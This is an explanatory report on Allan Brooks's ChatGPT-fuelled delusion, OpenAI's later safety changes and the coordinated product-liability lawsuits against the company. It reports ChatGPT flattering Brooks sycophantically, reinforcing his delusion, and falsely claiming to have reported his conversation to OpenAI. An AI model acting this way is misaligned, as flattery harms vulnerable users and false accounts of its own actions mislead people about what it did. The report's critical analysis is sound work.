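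Outside tests partly support OpenAI's claim. Vasan's laboratory and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* described the model as still far from safe for people in crisis.

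### GPT-4o's retirement and the models of 2026

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying users after some of them objected that they preferred the old model's warmth. Someone in Brooks's position could therefore have kept choosing GPT-4o, although OpenAI later began sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The same measure, whether people come back, had counted in HH's favor in April, but the push for more daily users doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened any safeguard.

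OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it still scored highest for sycophancy among the company's models. Developers could continue to build it into their own products through OpenAI's API.

Newer models look better, but there is little evidence on delusions beyond the simulation that 404 Media covered. OpenAI's results from May 2026 mostly concern other dangers. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation. The company reported that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide or self-harm. It did not give the starting rate,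 which could have risen from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30.

The method would suit a case like Brooks's, in which the messages looked harmless individually but were dangerous together. However, OpenAI limited the work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It named biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions but did not mention delusions.

### Which of Adler's recommendations OpenAI adopted

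OpenAI has followed some of the advice for AI companies in Adler's October 2025 analysis. The clearest gap is honesty about what ChatGPT can do. Adler cited ChatGPT's false claims to have reported Brooks's conversation to OpenAI, and a distressed user who died in April 2025 believing that ChatGPT was passing his messages to the company's executives. On 2 May 2025, three weeks before ChatGPT made the false claims to Brooks, OpenAI had promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch. Its later posts on mental health don't address false claims about ChatGPT's abilities. OpenAI could easily test for these by asking each new model to report a conversation and counting how often it falsely claims to have done so.

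Adler also wanted OpenAI's support teams to have enough staff to handle reports like Brooks's. OpenAI recruited more than 170 clinicians, but they wrote and rated responses for ChatGPT. The company announced no comparable change to its support teams.

OpenAI adopted part of the advice on classifiers. It now checks conversations for signs of distress, and after the April failure it committed to testing new models for sycophancy before release. But its detection tools mainly check whether the user is in trouble, whereas the classifiers Adler ran on the transcript assess what the chatbot writes. Brooks seemed happy for much of the three weeks, so a system that checked for ChatGPT's unwavering agreement could have raised an alarm much sooner.

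Adler also suggested a higher threshold for asking follow-up questions, which invite the user to keep talking. Milton reports that ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to continue this way, for example by asking whether he wanted to write a thesis. In October 2025, OpenAI published a sample reply to a user with delusions. It still ended with a question, though asking one may be reasonable when someone is frightened.

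Adler also suggested nudging users out of long sessions and into new chats. OpenAI's reminders only encourage breaks, after which a user can return to the same conversation, with all its earlier flattery still in place. A new chat would remove that text, and Gemini's second answer to Brooks shows how much a fresh start might help. The benefit is less certain with ChatGPT because, as Toner pointed out to the Times, its memory feature means that a new chat isn't really fresh. The nudge would work properly only if ChatGPT didn't carry the delusion into the new chat.

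## Brooks's campaign and his lawsuit

Milton reports that Brooks decided to sue OpenAI when he read the support agent's email admitting a critical failure. Brooks also posted his story in online AI communities to warn others about chatbots.

### The Human Line Project

Étienne Brisson, a young entrepreneur from Quebec, came across one of those posts on Reddit. After a similar crisis in his family, Brisson and his business partner, Benjamin Dorey, had founded the Human Line Project, which aims to change policy through research and litigation. Brisson contacted Brooks, and within two months their informal community had 60 members. The two men then opened a support group on the chat platform Discord. By January 2026 Brooks was overseeing more than 200 people.

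Strangers were also sending him frantic messages about their own chatbots. Brooks had kept his recruiting job throughout the three weeks in May but now struggled to concentrate on it. He resigned at the end of 2025 to work full time for the Human Line Project, where Brisson and Dorey fund his position.

Some members' stories are much like his. One man, convinced that he was close to a unified theory of physics, worked on it for five months and spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. He then sent his work to programmers he had hired, who found only meaningless code. Nobody had looked at Brooks's code in this way. Another member already had a diagnosed illness when ChatGPT praised his theory of the Big Bang. Many of the women in the group joined to get help for a man in their life.

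The group's growth is poor evidence of how common such cases are, because people join after something has gone wrong and press coverage helps them find the group. It has been more useful to researchers as a source of chat logs, and its members provided some of the 19 sets that Moore and colleagues analysed.

### What Brooks argues in public

"I think the whole world should read my entire chat," Brooks told Milton. He called it "a diary of my unravelling". The full transcript lets readers judge whether journalists and lawyers chose their quotations fairly, because it also includes the dull stretches and whatever caution ChatGPT showed.

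Brooks also compares AI to asbestos, borrowing the image from the writer and activist Cory Doctorow. He presents AI as a wonder material that people are installing everywhere and will one day have to rip out. The comparison works as a warning about adopting a technology before anyone understands its dangers. But asbestos fibres are inherently dangerous, while a chatbot's flattery varies with its training, as the April 2025 update showed. In his lawsuit, Brooks mostly asks for a safer ChatGPT with clear warnings, which would make little sense if removal were the only remedy.

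Brooks is asking for outside audits because he doesn't want to rely on OpenAI's word that it has made ChatGPT safer. He has a stake in the outcome, both as a plaintiff and as an employee of a campaign group, so there is reason to check his account against the transcript, and he has made it possible for others to do so.

### The seven lawsuits of November 2025

In June 2025 Brooks approached Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit that sues technology companies. Jain was already suing Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, over a teenager's suicide. She did not at first see how serious Brooks's situation was, because the cases she knew involved minors, but she changed her mind after more reports of delusions that summer. His lawyers took the case without charging him up front.

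They filed it on 6 November 2025 in Los Angeles Superior Court, against three OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. The same day, Jain's organisation and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed six other suits over ChatGPT, three in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. The lawyers summarised all seven in a petition published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Four concern people who died by suicide, one of them aged 17. Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin are suing over their own injuries, and the summary of Brooks's case is the only one that doesn't mention suicidal thoughts. His case therefore depends more than the others on whether a court will treat a delusion and its effects on him as a serious injury.

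The amended complaint by the Tech Justice Law Project and its partner makes five claims under California law.

| Claim | What Brooks must prove |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | ChatGPT is a product. Its design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits. The defect was a substantial factor in his harm. |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI knew of the danger, or could have known from the science of the time. Ordinary users would not have recognised it, and the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in his harm. |
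| Negligent design | OpenAI owed its users reasonable care, fell short of it in designing GPT-4o, and so contributed substantially to his harm. |
| Negligent failure to warn | OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger, a reasonably careful company would have warned users, and the missing warning contributed substantially to his harm. |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI engaged in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice that cost him money. |

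Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Negligence turns on the company's conduct.

### Design, warnings and cause

Brooks's lawyers have to show that OpenAI could have built something safer. They point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and argue that it could have cut off harmful conversations too. The comparison is weak because a request for the text of a named book can be recognised from a single message, but Brooks's messages mostly looked like curiosity about mathematics. The classifiers that Adler ran on the transcript are a better example of a safer design, although their rate of false alarms is unknown.

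The complaint also discusses GPT-4o's launch on 13 May 2024 at length. The lawyers allege that Altman brought the date forward to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has said that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", according to Milton. Even if the allegations are true, the events took place a year before Brooks asked about pi, and he probably used a version from March 2025. His lawyers would have to connect the rushed testing to the later version's flattery.

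Their argument about the type of testing is more promising. They infer, from a document OpenAI published with GPT-5, that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. Such tests can't detect a problem that develops over hundreds of messages. But ChatGPT was already praising Brooks extravagantly on the first day, and a fairly short test for sycophancy could have caught that.

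In the warning claims, the lawyers argue that a warning would have made Brooks more sceptical, but he was already sceptical enough to ask for more than fifty reality checks. He went wrong by asking ChatGPT for most of them. A notice that chatbots make mistakes would probably not have helped, because he could have asked ChatGPT whether it was making one. A useful warning would have told him that ChatGPT might call an idea brilliant whether or not it was sound. It would also have had to reach him early, since by 19 May he trusted ChatGPT over his brother.

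Brooks has stronger evidence about what OpenAI knew. Before his conversation began, executives had received the March 2025 emails from users with similar beliefs, and the company had withdrawn an update because it was sycophantic. The withdrawal could also help OpenAI. To win the punitive damages he seeks, Brooks must show that the company consciously disregarded his safety, and OpenAI can reply that it withdrew the update within days of the complaints.

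The psychiatric dispute over hidden vulnerability may matter less in court than in medicine. A substantial factor does not have to be the only cause, and American courts generally hold a careless defendant responsible even when the injured person was unusually fragile. Brooks still has to prove that ChatGPT's design contributed to his breakdown. His lawyers expect each side to ask the judge to exclude the other's experts.

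One theory behind the unfair competition claim is that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence, which fits the facts oddly because Brooks had come to it with a question about circles. Another, closer to his complaint, is that OpenAI advertised GPT-4o as safe while knowing that its safeguards often failed. The money at stake is small, because this law lets private plaintiffs recover what they paid but not damages for their suffering, and Milton puts Brooks's subscription at $275 a year. The claim matters mainly because it can support an injunction ordering OpenAI to change how it does business.

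### Whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. Product liability law covers products, not services, so if the court agrees with OpenAI, both strict liability claims fail, possibly before anyone argues about the transcript.

The law is unsettled on whether software is a product or a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have usually treated it as a service. Another National Law Review article contrasts two 2023 rulings on social media. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms*, a California court found Facebook more like a service and dismissed a negligent design claim, so Brooks may not be able to rely on his negligence claims either. In the other case, a federal court in California declined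 to classify whole platforms and instead considered whether each disputed function was a product.

Brooks's lawyers prefer the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against Character.AI. The court treated the chatbot as a product because the family's allegations concerned specific design features. Jain's organisation, now called Tech Justice Law, also takes the ruling to mean that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. That would help Brooks's lawyers counter the First Amendment defence they expect from OpenAI. But the ruling came early in the case, and a California state court doesn't have to follow it.

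Much in Brooks's case depends on whether sycophancy counts as a design feature or as part of the content ChatGPT wrote. American courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product, and OpenAI could argue that a bad theory of numbers is also just an idea. The best answer is that the flattery didn't depend on the theory. The April 2025 update changed how much ChatGPT flattered users, whatever they were asking about. A trait that engineers can adjust across millions of unrelated conversations looks much more like a design feature than like content.

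### The changes he wants and the privacy cost of alerts

Brooks is asking for unspecified damages and for an injunction that would require OpenAI to:

- change ChatGPT's design to reduce psychological dependency;
- alert a user's emergency contacts when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs;
- prevent false and misleading advice;
- display prominent warnings about dependency;
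- stop marketing ChatGPT as a productivity tool without safety disclosures;
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor;
- disclose its internal safety testing every year.

The audits and the yearly disclosure are the most practical items. They would address Georgetown Law's criticism of the measures OpenAI chose for itself. They would also apply to new models, which matters now that GPT-4o is gone from ChatGPT. No company can guarantee that a language model will never give false advice, but a court could enforce a narrower rule, such as a ban on ChatGPT claiming to have reported a conversation when it hasn't.

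Under the unfair competition claim, the lawyers also ask OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Brooks and other consumers that it obtained "without appropriate safeguards". Read broadly, this could cover much more than GPT-4o, and it would be a far more drastic remedy than any in the main list.

The alerts are the hardest demand to justify. Besides the roughly 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the complaint cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people. Even if the two groups overlap, the alerts would tell a huge number of relatives and friends about private conversations, and many of the alerts would be wrong.

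Catching someone like Brooks would make this worse, because he seemed cheerful and busy for most of the three weeks and a detector would need a low threshold to flag him. If that meant wrongly flagging one healthy user in 200, 800 million weekly users would produce four million false alarms a week. A novelist or a person with unusual religious beliefs might set one off. Some users would have reason to fear the person they had listed as a contact, and others might stop telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts.

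It is also uncertain whether an alert would have helped Brooks. His brother found out and warned him, but ChatGPT's replies persuaded Brooks to dismiss the warning. An alert in the first week might have worked better, before he had written to the National Security Agency and before he trusted ChatGPT so firmly. Asking users in advance whether they want alerts, and whom to contact, would remove much of the objection, but it would not cover users who declined.

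OpenAI also faces legal pressure over having people read users' chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action from September 2026 in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because people at outside companies read conversations without users' consent. An alert system with human reviewers would reduce false alarms, but it would require more strangers to read more chats.

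### The terms of use

Brooks's lawyers also challenged OpenAI's terms of use in advance. The terms send disputes to arbitration, a private process without a jury, and limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or the amount the user has paid for the service, whichever is greater. If a court enforced the terms against Brooks, he might recover a few hundred dollars at most.

California courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable. This generally requires both an unfair way of getting agreement and unfairly one-sided terms. To argue that OpenAI got agreement unfairly, the lawyers describe its sign-up page, which had a large black "Continue" button below a statement in faint text that clicking meant agreeing to the terms. Users had to follow a link to another page to read the terms. The lawyers cite the arbitration clause and the limit on damages as unfairly one-sided.

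The limit on damages looks harsh for a person claiming serious injury. The argument about the sign-up page has a gap, however, because the lawyers describe the page as it was in October 2025. Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 and bought his subscription in May 2025, so the argument depends on what he saw then. The lawyers add that the terms are especially unfair where a company has committed intentional torts (deliberate wrongs such as fraud or assault), but none of Brooks's five claims is for an intentional tort.

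### Another plaintiff's losses

The amended complaint contains passages that clearly belong to other people's cases. In the final request, the lawyers ask for judgment for "Plaintiff Allan Madden", which combines Brooks's first name with Hannah Madden's surname. Elsewhere they blame ChatGPT for the loss of "her job and apartment", and allege that it told "her" to quit her job, take on debt and avoid the police. They also say a "fatal injury" occurred in California, though Brooks is alive and lives in Ontario.

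These mistakes make the complaint unreliable on what Brooks lost. He did not lose his job in May 2025. According to Milton, his work suffered and he used up a week of holiday, but he was still employed when his lawyers filed the suit and later resigned to take the post at the Human Line Project. The complaint is more specific about the damage to his professional reputation, since he had used his LinkedIn account to tell cryptographers about a breakthrough that didn't exist. Lawyers can correct a complaint, and the errors don't affect the time-stamped messages, but a jury awarding damages would need a clear account of his losses.

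The technical passages should also be read with care. The lawyers define ChatGPT's memory feature as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which is memorisation. The memory feature actually carries details between a user's conversations. The petition has its own copying errors, listing wrongful death claims for Madden and Irwin, who are both alive.

### Coordination and the position in late 2026

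OpenAI told Milton that Brooks's experience was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and promised to keep improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. As of Milton's article in March 2026, the company had not filed a defence to Brooks's lawsuit.

By then his case had become part of a larger proceeding. On 14 November 2025 his lawyers had asked for one judge to handle all seven of their cases and an eighth, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died. They estimated that preparing the eight for trial would require questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later case, opposed it.

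Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted the request to coordinate the cases on 3 February 2026. By then there were twelve. He recommended San Francisco as the location and paused the cases until a coordination judge took over. The proceeding is officially titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP, 5431). Despite the title, the order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

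Coordination lets the plaintiffs share evidence and avoids contradictory rulings, but doesn't require a single trial. Brooks's case could benefit from internal documents that he might struggle to obtain alone, including any that show whether OpenAI was running its classifiers in May 2025. A ruling in a very different case, such as one about a child's suicide, could also decide the main legal question in his.

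The proceeding has grown quickly. It included 19 lawsuits when the court made Rachel Lanier one of the lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that same week, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

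By 1 December, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question, and the cases may end before the court answers it. Brooks's lawyers told the court that coordination makes a settlement more likely. A settlement could bring him money and even some of the changes he wants, without a public trial of what OpenAI knew.
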